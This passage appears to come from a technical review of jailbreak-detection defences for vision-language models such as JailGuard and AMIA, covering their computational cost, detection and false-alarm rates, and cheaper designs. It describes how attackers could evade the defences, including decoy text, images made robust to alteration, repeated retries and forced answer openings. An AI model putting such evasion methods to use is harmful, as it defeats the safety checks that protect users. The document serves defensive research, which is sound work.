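The saving from batching also depends on spare capacity. A busy server already groups requests from different users to keep its arithmetic units occupied, so the variants take up space that those requests could use. Suppose a processor with 80 GB of memory has room, after loading the model, for the caches of about 130 answers of the length used here. It can serve about 130 users at once without a defence, but only 14 if each request needs nine answers.

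An operator therefore needs about nine times as much hardware to serve the same number of users, however the software schedules the work. Without more hardware, requests would queue on a server that is already close to its limit. The decoding processor in *A Matter of Stages* was close to its limit at four answers per second, and JailGuard would raise that load to 36.

This is why latency needs to be measured separately from throughput, the number of requests a system completes per second. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which presents a guard model, reports both, once with single inputs and once with batches of 50. Timing a single request to batched JailGuard would show a modest delay and miss most of the added computation.

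### Cache reuse and long answers

Prefix caching saves little of this work, because it stops at the altered image, which normally comes before the question in LLaVA's input. Although the question is unchanged, its keys and values above the first layer depend on the image, so the model has to compute them again. If the question came first, the server could reuse the keys and values of its 60 tokens, but that would save only about 6% of the operations for each variant.

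Altering only the text takes much less computation when the image comes before the text, because the server can process the 576 visual tokens once and reuse the results for every variant. The original and eight variants then need 576 + 9 × 360 = 3,816 token computations instead of 8,424, or about four times the undefended amount instead of nine. But an attack that depends on the image would reach the model unaltered in every variant.

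The cache can't reduce the computation needed for the answers, because the model writes each one from scratch. Every token added to the typical answer length requires another 14 billion operations without a defence and 126 billion with one. If answers grow from 300 to 1,000 tokens, the computation for the eight variants rises from 1.0 × 10¹⁴ to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, but the defended total is still nine times the undefended one.

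Waiting time grows even faster with answer length, since it depends mainly on decoding. If the LLaVA answers in the 2024 timings reached the 300-token limit, a 1,000-token answer would take about 21 seconds at the same speed, and generating eight of them one after another would take nearly three minutes. CIDER would still add 1.02 seconds, because it runs before the model starts generating.

### Newer measurements

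Current models can answer much faster than the older ones in the 2024 table. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports average times per answer without a defence of 0.74 seconds for Qwen3-VL-2B, 1.34 seconds for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.86 seconds for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. At 1.34 seconds per answer, answering eight variants one after another and then the original would take about 12 seconds.

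In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) ran JailGuard with eight variants on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google, and recorded a median of about 12.9 seconds per input. If they sent the requests in turn, each answer took about 1.6 seconds, which is within Zhang and colleagues' range of one to two seconds. Azov and colleagues warn that they timed different methods in different serving environments, so the results support qualitative comparisons but not exact ratios.

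These results suggest that newer models have reduced the delay in seconds without changing the multiple. In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call perturbation-based detection impractical for real-time use. That is fair for a chat service that runs the variants one after another, but less clearly true of a batched system with spare capacity, or of work such as sorting uploaded documents overnight, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

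*DefenSee* (2025) describes a defence that also makes variants of an image, but transcribes them and checks whether the image and text are consistent before the target model answers. With this defence, requests took about 6.68 seconds each on average, measured over 50 harmless and 50 malicious requests. This includes the time the target model takes to answer, so the defence adds less than that.

Wang and colleagues found much lower overhead for text when they ran SmoothLLM, the voting defence, with Llama-3-8B on Nvidia H800 processors. It was among a group of defences that generally added no more than half a second to harmless requests, and they report no additional memory use.

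This appears to conflict with the figures for JailGuard, since running copies in turn should take much longer and running them together should use more memory. Short text prompts may explain the difference. Llama-3-8B shares keys and values to save space, and needs about 0.13 megabytes of cache per token. Ten copies of 400 tokens each, including the answers, would therefore take up only about half a gigabyte, which could seem negligible next to the memory used by a separate guard model. This explanation is an inference. If it is right, we could infer little from Wang and colleagues' result about requests with images, where each variant can add hundreds or thousands of visual tokens.

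### How to read an overhead figure

Readers can compare overhead figures only if they know the baseline for each percentage, the hardware, the batch size and the length of the answers.

The percentage overhead can depend heavily on whether the baseline is prefill alone or the whole response. In the A100 example, a detector that needs one extra forward pass over the input would add 100% to prefill but only about 1% to the time for a 300-token answer. For JailGuard, the ratio is much the same with either baseline because it repeats both prefill and decoding.

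Percentage overhead depends on the speed of the protected model, even when the denominator is defined the same way. CIDER adds 1.02 seconds, which is 19% of InstructBLIP's answer time and 3% of MiniGPT-4's. The overhead of the defence in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* falls from 17.6% on Qwen3-VL-2B to 9.4% on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The paper attributes this to the detector adding a nearly constant amount of overhead, but the added time rises from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds. The percentage falls because the model's own answer time rises faster.

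A count of forward passes can also understate the time. Azov and colleagues' own detector uses one forward pass and then searches a stored collection of internal values from known inputs. For an image input on Gemma-3-4B, the pass took 174 milliseconds and the search took 1,024 milliseconds, although a lighter version cut the search to under 50. The reported times exclude the image encoder and the transfer of data between processors, so they aren't directly comparable with the time for a whole request.

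The added delay also depends on whether the request is harmful. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) timed several defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 50 harmless and 50 harmful queries. The defences generally slowed the harmless queries, but most made the harmful ones faster because refusals are short. Wang and colleagues likewise found that some prompt checks shortened response times when tested with attacks. An average over equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests therefore understates the delay ordinary users would experience.

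*DoubtProbe* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of its timing method. Timing starts when a request enters the defence and stops at the final decision, or at the answer if there is one. Most methods run on the same Qwen2.5-72B server, one request at a time. The procedure uses a warm-up run and three measurements per prompt, alternates between defences so that changes in server load affect them equally, and separates harmless from harmful requests. However, it uses only five prompts of each kind, and testing one request at a time can't show how many fewer users a busy server could handle.

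## How much detection does the extra computation buy?

In its developers' image test, JailGuard caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 21% of harmless requests, using eight extra answers per request. It usually did worse on other models and datasets. In two later tests, its score separated attacks from harmless requests no better than guessing.

### The image test

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on MiniGPT-4 with 400 attacks and 600 harmless requests. Half of the attacks used images with optimised pixel changes, and the other half showed the sensitive words of a harmful request as text in the image, either on a blank background or in a picture generated by Stable Diffusion. Every attack had already worked on the undefended model, so recall here is the share of successful attacks that JailGuard would have stopped.

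The table compares JailGuard with two defences that need less computation. ECSO uses the multimodal model itself to check whether the input and the model's answer are harmful, and Self-reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
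| JailGuard, default mix | 82.90% | 74.00% | 88.25% | 20.7% |
| JailGuard, blur only | 79.50% | 73.49% | 76.25% | 18.3% |
| ECSO | 70.70% | 82.42% | 34.00% | 4.8% |
| Self-reminder | 61.50% | 60.87% | 10.50% | 4.5% |

JailGuard flagged 353 of the 400 attacks. These made up 74% of everything it flagged, so it must have flagged 477 inputs in total, including 124 of the 600 harmless requests (20.7%).

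ECSO and Self-reminder raised far fewer false alarms but missed most of the attacks. The accuracy column only partly shows this because 60% of the inputs are harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 60%, almost as much as Self-reminder.

Mixing mutators improved detection without adding computation. When JailGuard used only rotation, only blur or only posterisation for all eight variants, its recall was 76 to 77% and its false positive rate was about 18%. The default mix of all three raised recall by at least 11 percentage points and the false positive rate by 2 to 3 points.

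These results may be optimistic, partly because they include data used to tune the detector. Zhang and colleagues also took the harmless requests from datasets used to train LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and a model may answer familiar kinds of pictures and questions more consistently than new ones.

### One attack in a hundred requests

Attacks made up 40% of the test set. If a service instead received 100 attacks in 10,000 requests, JailGuard would flag 88 of the attacks and 2,046 of the 9,900 harmless requests, at the rates from the image test. About 4% of the flagged requests would be attacks.

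To do this, the model would generate 80,000 answers to variants, or about 900 for every attack caught. JailGuard would also flag 23 harmless requests for each attack it caught. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, the model would generate about 9,000 answers for every attack caught, and 0.4% of flagged requests would be attacks.

If one request in 100 were an attack, JailGuard would need a false positive rate of about 0.9%, with the same recall, for half of the requests it flagged to be attacks. ECSO would also fall short of half, with attacks making up about 7% of the requests it flagged, and it would miss two-thirds of the attacks.

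An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then catch fewer attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose their threshold mainly for accuracy, and found that image mutators usually did best with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03. On a set with 40% attacks, the most accurate threshold produces many more false alarms than a public service could accept. The 88% recall was therefore measured at a threshold that a service with few attacks would probably not use.

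### What more variants add

Zhang and colleagues also varied N from 2 to 32 on their smaller sample of 200 image inputs and 1,000 text inputs. With the default mix, recall rose from 60% to 100% on images and from 66.25% to 100% on text. But for most mutators, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants and then fell, because harmless requests also had more chances to produce an unusual answer.

One harmless question asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. The model answered more than 70% of the variants with nearly the same sentence. With enough variants, it also gave the same core answer in very different words, and the divergence reached 0.11, more than five times the text threshold.

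A simple probability model explains both trends. Let p be the chance that one variant breaks an attack, and q the chance that one variant disturbs the answer to a harmless request. Suppose that one such variant is enough to flag the input and that variants behave independently. Then

recall = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If recall is 60% with two variants, (1 − p)² is 0.4 and p is about 37%. With eight variants, the predicted recall is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. The false positive rate of 20.7% with eight variants implies that q is about 2.9%.

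Because p is much larger than q, the first few variants catch many attacks and flag few harmless requests, so accuracy rises. It then falls because few attacks are left to catch, while false positives keep increasing at almost the same rate.

Altering each variant more strongly can also catch more attacks without requiring extra answers, but it tends to raise both p and q. Among the text mutators, inserting punctuation caught 65.70% of attacks and flagged 8% of harmless requests. Replacing words with synonyms, which changes the meaning more, caught 79.30% but flagged 28%. Translating the prompt into another language and back did better than synonyms on both measures, catching 83.43% and flagging 21%, so the type of alteration matters as well as its strength.

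### Do variants fail independently?

The predicted recall of 97% for eight images is well above the 88.25% that Zhang and colleagues measured. The 60% comes from the 200-input subset, while the 88.25% comes from the full dataset.

If the subset had the same proportion of attacks as the full set, it contained about 80 attacks. With so few, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true recall between about 49% and 71%. Even if recall with two variants were 49%, the predicted recall with eight would be 93%. For the prediction to be 88.25%, recall with two variants would have to be about 41%.

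The text results show a similar gap, and chance is a less likely explanation there because the subset was five times as large. With recall of 66.25% for two variants, the simple model predicts almost 99% for eight, but recall on the full dataset was 86.10%. It therefore seems wrong to assume that every variant of every attack has the same independent chance of failing.

A likely reason is that some attacks are more fragile than others, so an attack that survives one blur is more likely to survive the next. For example, suppose that each variant has a 60% chance of breaking each attack in a fragile group, which makes up 57% of attacks, and a 15% chance of breaking each of the rest. Recall would then be 60% with two variants, 88% with eight and nearly 100% with 32, close to all three measured values. Many other splits would fit too, so this one is only an illustration.

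The table compares the two models, with q fixed at 2.9% for harmless requests. Accuracy for the two-group model is based on the test set's mix of 40% attacks.

| Variants | Recall, equal attacks | Recall, two groups | False positive rate | Accuracy, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 6% | 81% |
| 4 | 84% | 76% | 11% | 84% |
| 8 | 97% | 88% | 21% | 83% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% | 76% |
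| 32 | ~100% | ~100% | 60% | 64% |

In the two-group model, going from 8 to 16 variants doubles the extra computation and catches another 9% of attacks, but it also flags another 16% of harmless requests. The added computation mostly helps catch the robust attacks.

The modelled accuracy peaks at about five variants, below the measured range of 6 to 14. Harmless requests probably also differ in how often they produce varied answers. A request for creative suggestions may do so every time, while a simple factual question almost never does. The false positive rate would then rise quickly at first and more slowly once JailGuard had flagged most of the open-ended requests.

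A fixed threshold also becomes less sensitive to a single unusual answer as N grows. In the earlier example, seven similar answers and one refusal gave a largest divergence of about 0.06. With 31 similar answers and one refusal, the same similarities give about 0.018, which is below the image threshold of 0.025. This would slow the rise in false positives, but it also means one broken variant is no longer always enough to catch an attack.

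### The protected model's own safety training

JailGuard usually needs the protected model to refuse once an alteration has weakened an attack, so its results depend on that model's safety training.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues measured this by running JailGuard on five models with 800 attacks, made by pairing 160 harmful questions with optimised images.

| Protected model | Attacks detected by JailGuard |
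|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 32.25% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.50% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% |
| Qwen-VL | 77.50% |
| GPT-4V | 94.00% |

CIDER's developers attribute the range to differences in safety training. Their detector doesn't rely on the protected model's answers, and it caught about 80% of attacks whichever model it protected.

It would take a lot of extra computation to make up for weak safety training. If Xu and colleagues used eight variants, p is about 5% for InstructBLIP under the simple model. Reaching the 88% detection rate from the original image test would then take about 44 variants. Using that many would also flag about 72% of harmless requests, if they followed the same pattern as on MiniGPT-4.

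But these detection rates aren't directly comparable with the original recall figures. Xu and colleagues counted every attack in their set, whether or not it worked on the model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 57% on MiniGPT-4. Even when an attack fails, JailGuard flags it if the model refuses all its variants. Some of the 94% on GPT-4V may therefore be attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

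Safety training also doesn't fully explain the result for InstructBLIP. Xu and colleagues call the model poorly aligned when discussing its low detection rate, but later list it among the strongly aligned models because few attacks succeeded on it. InstructBLIP may often have given consistent answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, which would keep both its attack success rate and its detection rate low.

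The attack success rate was slightly higher with JailGuard on GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. A detector that only blocks requests can't make the remaining answers more harmful, so the increase was probably random variation between runs. The result suggests that JailGuard blocked few of the attacks that worked on those models.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that a stronger model helps. When they ran 100 text attacks on GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5, detection improved by 2 to 13% depending on the mutator. They had selected attacks that worked on GPT-3.5, so GPT-4o may simply have refused more of them. They also warn that a much weaker model, such as GPT-2, might give meaningless and inconsistent answers to complex prompts and so raise many false alarms.

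### Results on newer models and other datasets

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) proposes a detector based on the protected model's internal values and compares it with JailGuard on two newer open models. The test set contained roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, some with images and some with text alone.

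| Protected model | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 86.0% | 35.3% | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1% | 51.9% | 0.440 |

JailGuard's recall on LLaVA-v1.6 was close to its recall in the original test, but it flagged over a third of harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-VL, it flagged more than half of harmless requests. If one request in 100 were an attack, about 2.4% of flagged requests on LLaVA-v1.6 and 1.2% on Qwen2.5-VL would be attacks. Flagging requests at random would give 1%.

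An AUROC of 0.44 means that attacks tended to score lower than harmless requests. The researchers found that Qwen2.5-VL refused some of the optimised image attacks under most alterations. Its answers were consistent, so divergence was low and JailGuard missed these attacks, although the model was safe against them. Other prompts jailbroke the model under repeated alterations, and these were real failures.

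Divergence detects attacks best when a model is vulnerable to the original attack but refuses some of the altered copies. JailGuard can therefore score poorly on a model that reliably refuses the original attack, even though that model is no less safe. A false positive, however, is an error no matter how safe the model is, because the flagged request was harmless.

Nian and colleagues tested JailGuard on a version of MiniGPT-4 with a 13-billion-parameter language model, and its overall AUROC was 0.477. They combined three sets of attacks with harmless questions from MM-Vet, which tests skills such as reading text in images, spatial awareness and mathematics. AUROC was 0.803 on JailBreakV-28K, which includes jailbreak prompts transferred from text models, but only 0.518 on FigStep, which puts harmful instructions into images as text, and 0.471 on MM-SafetyBench, which combines harmful questions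 with related images.

The MM-SafetyBench result is surprising because Zhang and colleagues also used MiniGPT-4 and took their 200 attacks with text in the image from the same benchmark. JailGuard caught 353 attacks in total, and at most 200 of them were optimised attacks, so it must have caught at least 153 of the 200 with text in the image.

The difference may have several causes. Zhang and colleagues included only attacks that had already worked, and unsuccessful attacks are more likely to produce consistent answers. The harmless requests also differed, and rotation or blur can easily change the answer to a question about text or position. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model. JailGuard's default threshold and mix of mutations may not work well on other models.

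### Why some requests defeat the comparison

Disagreement between answers is only an indirect sign of an attack, and harmless requests can produce it too. Most of this harmless disagreement comes from open-ended requests, such as the one for group names, and adding variants makes the problem worse. An operator could also run unaltered copies of the request to measure the natural variation, but this would require generating even more answers.

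Zhang and colleagues suggest using another AI system to filter out open-ended requests before the comparison. This filter might reduce false alarms, but it would need to recognise attacks phrased as creative tasks.

Harmless requests that sound dangerous also cause false positives. A model may usually answer such a request but occasionally refuse it, and one refusal can be enough to flag it.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports that rotation also caused many false positives on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. If the question is about the text on a label, turning the photograph upside down may make the text unreadable to the model and so change its answer.

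Conversely, the defences miss attacks because the alterations leave too much of the input intact. Text in an image can stay readable after a mild blur or a small rotation, and a request like the story writer's question about smuggling keeps its meaning when the wording changes.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how many errors better mutator choices could prevent. They counted an input as correct if at least one mutator in the default mix classified it correctly when used alone. By this measure, the image mix could reach 98.20% accuracy and the text mix 95.89%.

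These upper bounds assume that someone chooses the right mutator for each input, which would require already knowing the right answer. If three detectors were each about 80% accurate and made unrelated errors, at least one would be right about 99% of the time by chance. A figure of 98.20% therefore doesn't show that an operator could predict which mutator to use.

### Attackers who know about the defence

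Zhang and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, in which a decoy full of repeated words draws the targeted mutators away from the jailbreak. They also tried the decoy on the random mutators, again with 200 text prompts on GPT-3.5.

| Mutator | Original attacks detected | Adaptive attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Targeted insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Random replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% |
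| Random insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The largest drop was 6 points. The random mutators, which don't choose particular sentences, also lost 1.5 to 2 points, so misleading the targeted mutators did not cause all of the decline. Even with the decoy, targeted mutators caught slightly more attacks than their random versions.

Zhang and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks have little effect because attackers can't know where the random alterations will fall. That randomness only partly protects JailGuard, because an attacker doesn't need to know the exact alterations if the attack can survive most of them. The decoy test covered attacks on how the targeted mutators select sentences, but not jailbreaks that were themselves made more resistant to alteration.

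The test also didn't cover images. JailGuard's image mutators don't select important regions, so a decoy has no direct equivalent there. A more relevant test would optimise an image while repeatedly rotating, blurring and posterising it, keeping only changes that work across many random versions. The SmoothVLM paper tested a similar attack against random masking, and it rarely succeeded. That attack had to fit inside a small patch, whereas JailGuard also has to deal with changes across the whole image.

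An attacker could evade detection most of the time without making an attack immune to every alteration. If the attacker reduced p from 37% to 5%, the simple model predicts that recall with eight variants would fall from 97% to 34%. If p fell to q, attacks and harmless requests would be equally likely to be flagged, and adding variants would no longer help distinguish them.

Random mutators may also give attackers a chance to retry. If JailGuard caught an attack 88.25% of the time and each attempt were independent, the attack would have a 71% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. That chance could be much lower for particularly fragile attacks and much higher for particularly robust ones. An operator could limit this by blocking repeated attempts. The recall figures from these tests cover only a single submission of each attack.

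## Can the altered copies be made cheaper?

The extra computation in an input-mutation defence depends on how many variants the model answers, how many tokens each one involves, how large the answering model is, and what share of requests goes through the check. An operator can reduce any of these, but doing so usually makes detection somewhat worse. Two other defences work without comparing complete answers. AMIA alters the image once, and RESTA adds noise to the model's internal representation of the input.

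### Fewer variants

Zhang and colleagues recommend four to six variants instead of eight when resources are short. With four, a request that passes the check takes five times as much computation as an undefended request, instead of nine times, and the extra memory they estimated for MiniGPT-4 falls from 3.95 GB to about 2 GB. If the variants run in one batch, users would hardly notice the difference, since the wait for the first word in the A100 example falls only from 2.9 to about 2.5 seconds.

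Zhang and colleagues report that reducing the number of variants from eight to four doesn't significantly lower accuracy, partly because false alarms fall along with recall, as in the two-group model of fragile and robust attacks. A public service that receives few attacks might therefore prefer four variants even if computation were not a constraint.

An operator who reduces N should also adjust two other settings, the first of which is the threshold. At the similarities used in the earlier examples, one refusal gives a largest divergence of about 0.10 among four answers and 0.06 among eight.

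Using fewer variants also makes it more likely that the random mix of mutators leaves one out. The chance that no variant is posterised is 15% with eight variants and 39% with four. Assigning a fixed number of variants to each mutator would avoid these gaps without adding computation.

### Stopping early

JailGuard flags a request if any two answers diverge enough, so it could generate the variants one at a time and stop at the first divergence. This would greatly reduce the number of variants needed to detect an attack. If each variant has a 37% chance of breaking the attack, the check needs about three on average.

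A harmless request, however, has to pass all eight variants. If 1% of requests are attacks and there are no false alarms, the average is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 3, or about 7.95 variants per request. At the false positive rate from the image test, the average would be about 7.2, but almost all of that saving would come from stopping early on harmless requests that are wrongly flagged.

Early stopping works better when the defence uses a majority vote. SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if a majority of the answers are harmful. If the first five of ten copies produce safe answers, the remaining five can't change the verdict, so the operator can skip them. An ordinary request would then need half the computation.

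A divergence detector could get a similar saving from a sequential test, which can stop either to flag a request or to accept it. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. It updates a likelihood ratio after each observation and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. The ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the request is an attack than if it is harmless. For a fixed amount of evidence and a fixed false positive rate, a threshold on this ratio catches the most attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* uses this result to justify its own detector.

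If the detector compares each variant's answer with the answer to the original request, a variant disagrees 37% of the time for an attack and 2.9% of the time for a harmless request. A disagreement is therefore about 13 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless request, and an agreement is about two-thirds as likely. On a logarithmic scale, one disagreement is about six times as strong as evidence for an attack as one agreement is against it.

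A simple rule would start a score at zero, add 6 for each disagreement and subtract 1 for each agreement. It would accept the request if the score reaches −5 and flag it at 10 or more. Most harmless requests would pass after five variants. The table compares this rule with two fixed-size tests, using calculated rather than measured values.

| Rule | Variants per harmless request | False positive rate | Recall, equal attacks | Recall, two groups |
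|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight variants, flag any disagreement | 8 | 21% | 97% | 88% |
| Twelve variants, flag three or more disagreements | 12 | 0.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Sequential rule | 6.1 | 0.7% | 89% | 71% |

The sequential rule needs about half as many variants as a fixed test with similar error rates. It produces far fewer false positives than the eight-variant test but misses more attacks, especially if some are robust to mutation. The false positive rates are optimistic because they assume that all harmless requests behave alike, but the rule could flag an open-ended request after just two variants.

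The sequential rule also loses most of the benefit of batching. In the A100 example, generating six answers one after another would take about 13 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for a batch of eight. Sequential testing therefore suits a busy service short of hardware better than one where waiting time matters most. Running the variants in pairs would be a compromise.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply a sequential test to altered copies. The closest work is *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences for text models. It describes a sequential monitor that detects when a conversation becomes harmful by adding up a likelihood ratio for each turn and raising an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. This doesn't show how many altered copies a single request would need.

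### Comparing only the opening words

The operator could also limit each variant's answer to about its first 20 tokens. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might be enough: a model usually goes on to comply if it begins with "Sure, this is" and to refuse if it begins with "Sorry, but I cannot".

For a request with an image, truncation saves much more time than computation. In the earlier example with a 300-token answer, each variant still has to process the image and question, so cutting its answer to 20 tokens only reduces its total from 936 tokens to 656. The computation for a request that passes falls from nine times the undefended amount to 6.6 times. But generating the answer is the slow part, and it falls from 300 steps to 20. With the variants in one batch, the wait for the first word falls from 2.9 seconds to about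 0.4.

Truncating the answers hides any difference that appears after the cutoff. Some jailbreaks specify the answer's opening words. One attack in JailGuard's dataset tells the model to begin by repeating a particular question, and each request in another dataset of image attacks includes "Answer with 'Absolutely, here's'". If a model writes the opening and then refuses, the first 20 tokens look like compliance. Short samples could also cause false alarms, since two harmless answers may open differently and then state the same fact. The operator would have to choose a new threshold.

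There is good evidence that a model's opening tokens contain information useful for detecting jailbreaks. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies a request from the probabilities that a text model assigns to its first few output tokens, without making altered copies. On Vicuna, the method caught 99% of GCG attacks and 79% of PAIR attacks, and wrongly flagged 12.5% of ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset.

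In the closest test with altered copies, Hase and colleagues gave a text model ten copies of a prompt, each with some characters changed, and chose each of the first 20 output tokens by a vote across the copies. The model then continued the answer from the original prompt. On Vicuna, this reduced GCG's success rate from 94% to 44%, while SmoothLLM, which applies the vote to complete answers, reduced it to 7%. PAIR's success rate was slightly lower with the 20-token vote (63.4%) than with SmoothLLM (65.8%).

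These results don't isolate the effect of truncation because the two methods also altered the text in different ways. The short vote exposes the model to the intact attack after token 20, and it is a vote rather than a divergence test. No published study appears to measure JailGuard's recall and false positive rate on images when the answers are shortened.

### A smaller model for the variants

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model to generate the variants' answers. If it had a tenth of the protected model's weights and used the same number of tokens, eight variants would add 0.8 times the compute of one answer from the protected model, instead of eight times.

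They call this speculative decoding, but the term normally refers to a method in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one forward pass, keeping only those consistent with its own predictions. That method speeds up generation without changing the distribution of answers, so JailGuard would detect the same attacks. But the large model still processes every token, so the operator saves time but not computation.

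Having the small model write the answers on its own would save both, but the check would test the small model instead of the large one. An optimised image that jailbreaks the large model may have no effect on the small one. JailGuard's refusal rule still catches the attack if the small model refuses every variant, but the attack passes if the small model can't read the text in the image and gives the same irrelevant description each time.

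Zhang and colleagues warn that a substitute model with weaker safety training or lower capability could reduce detection. JailGuard's detection rates vary widely across the models it protects, which suggests that this concern is justified. The only substitute they tested was GPT-4o, a stronger model, so they did not test the cheaper option.

### Screening requests before making variants

A much larger saving is possible if most requests never reach the variants. Suppose a quick check costs 5% of an answer and passes 10% of traffic on to the eight-variant test. The average added cost is

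0.05 + 0.10 × 8 = 0.85

of an answer per request, instead of 8. Nine users in ten would wait only for the quick check.

The variants can't catch an attack that the quick check fails to flag. Overall recall is the share of attacks that the check flags multiplied by the share of those that the variants catch. If the check flags 90% of attacks and the variants catch 88% of those, overall recall is about 79%, and it could not exceed 90% even if the variants caught every flagged attack.

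Screening would also reduce false alarms. Of 10,000 requests with 100 attacks, the check in this example would forward 90 attacks and 910 harmless requests. At JailGuard's rates from the image test, the variants would then flag about 79 attacks and 188 harmless requests, so about 30% of flagged requests would be attacks, compared with 4% without screening. The 30% figure is probably optimistic, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look suspicious, so these requests may produce inconsistent answers more often than ordinary ones do.

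*CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, measures a two-stage system on text. The first stage takes 8 milliseconds to score each request. Requests that score between 0.3 and 0.7 go to a second stage, where the model generates a short verdict. The results below come from 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests in WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreak prompts.

| Method | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
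|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 264 (88%) | 13 (6%) |
| Generated verdict only | 289 (96%) | 30 (14%) |
| Two stages | 279 (93%) | 32 (15%) |

The two-stage system sent only 129 of the 510 requests to the second stage. It caught more attacks than the first stage alone, but it had about as many false alarms as generating a verdict for every request. Some of the difference may come from the thresholds, because the two-stage system flags requests that score between 0.2 and 0.3 without sending them to the second stage, while the first stage alone lets them pass.

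The second stage handled about 34% of the full set of 2,210 requests. At that rate, replacing the short verdict with eight variants would add 2.7 answers per request on average. The published precision and recall imply that about nine in ten requests in this set were attacks, so the second stage would handle a different share of ordinary traffic.

*CT0* shows that screening can work, but no published test appears to use altered copies as the second stage. Several existing detectors could serve as the first stage. Azov and colleagues' detector needs one forward pass and no generated answer. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a detector that checks a finished answer through the key-value cache, using about a thousandth of the computation needed to generate a 2,000-token sequence. With that detector, the model would have to write its ordinary answer before the operator knew whether to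 make altered copies.

### AMIA: one altered image

AMIA alters an image once and generates one answer. It comes from a different research group than JailGuard, although the first authors share a surname. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *AMIA*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the image into 16 patches.
2. Use a separate encoder, VisRAG-Ret, to convert each patch and the user's text into vectors.
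3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each patch and the text.
4. Black out the three patches with the lowest similarity.
5. Ask the model to state the essential intention of the request in one sentence, paying attention to safety, law and ethics, and then to answer it.

The masking is meant to disrupt optimised pixel changes without hiding the part of the picture the user asked about. Stating the intention puts any harmful purpose into words, which should help the language model use its safety training to recognise it. The model writes the intention and the answer in one run.

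Zhang, Miao and colleagues tested AMIA on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Across the three models and four datasets, AMIA raised average defence success (100% minus the attack success rate) from 52.4% to 81.7%. The averages for each dataset, calculated from their results, show where the improvement came from.

| Dataset | Type of attack | No defence | AMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful words and related pictures | 27.2% | 45.4% |
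| FigStep | Harmful instructions written in the image | 77.4% | 99.3% |
| VisualAdv-Harmbench | Optimised images | 42.0% | 82.1% |
| AdvBench-constrain64 | Optimised images | 62.9% | 100% |

AMIA still failed on more than half of MM-SafetyBench. On Qwen2-VL, it succeeded less often there than Self-reminder, which adds a safety instruction (42.2% against 46.8%). Self-reminder averaged 66.2% across all the tests, so the instruction alone might account for a good part of AMIA's gain.

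The scoring differs between datasets. On MM-SafetyBench, an attack counts as successful unless the model explicitly rejects it. On the other three, a ChatGPT judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and scores of 1 to 3 count as successful defences. A score of 3 includes answers that engage with the harmful request without precautions but aren't "glaringly inappropriate". This lenient scoring helps explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B appears to resist 84% of FigStep attacks with no defence.

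An ablation on LLaVA-1.5-13B separates the effect of masking from that of intention analysis. It measures defence success on VisualAdv-Harmbench and accuracy on MMVP, a test of ordinary questions about images.

| Defence | Defence success | MMVP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 64.3% |
| Masking by relevance | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Intention analysis | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Intention analysis and random masking | 88.9% | 58.7% |
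| Both parts of AMIA | 89.5% | 63.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from intention analysis, which has little to do with mutation. Masking adds another 11 percentage points. Choosing the patches by relevance barely improves safety over random masking, but it keeps accuracy on ordinary questions more than four points higher.

Accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average across MMVP and two other general tests. These tests cover objects, diagrams and visual reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether AMIA makes models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Without a test of that, AMIA's results can't be compared directly with JailGuard's false positive rate.

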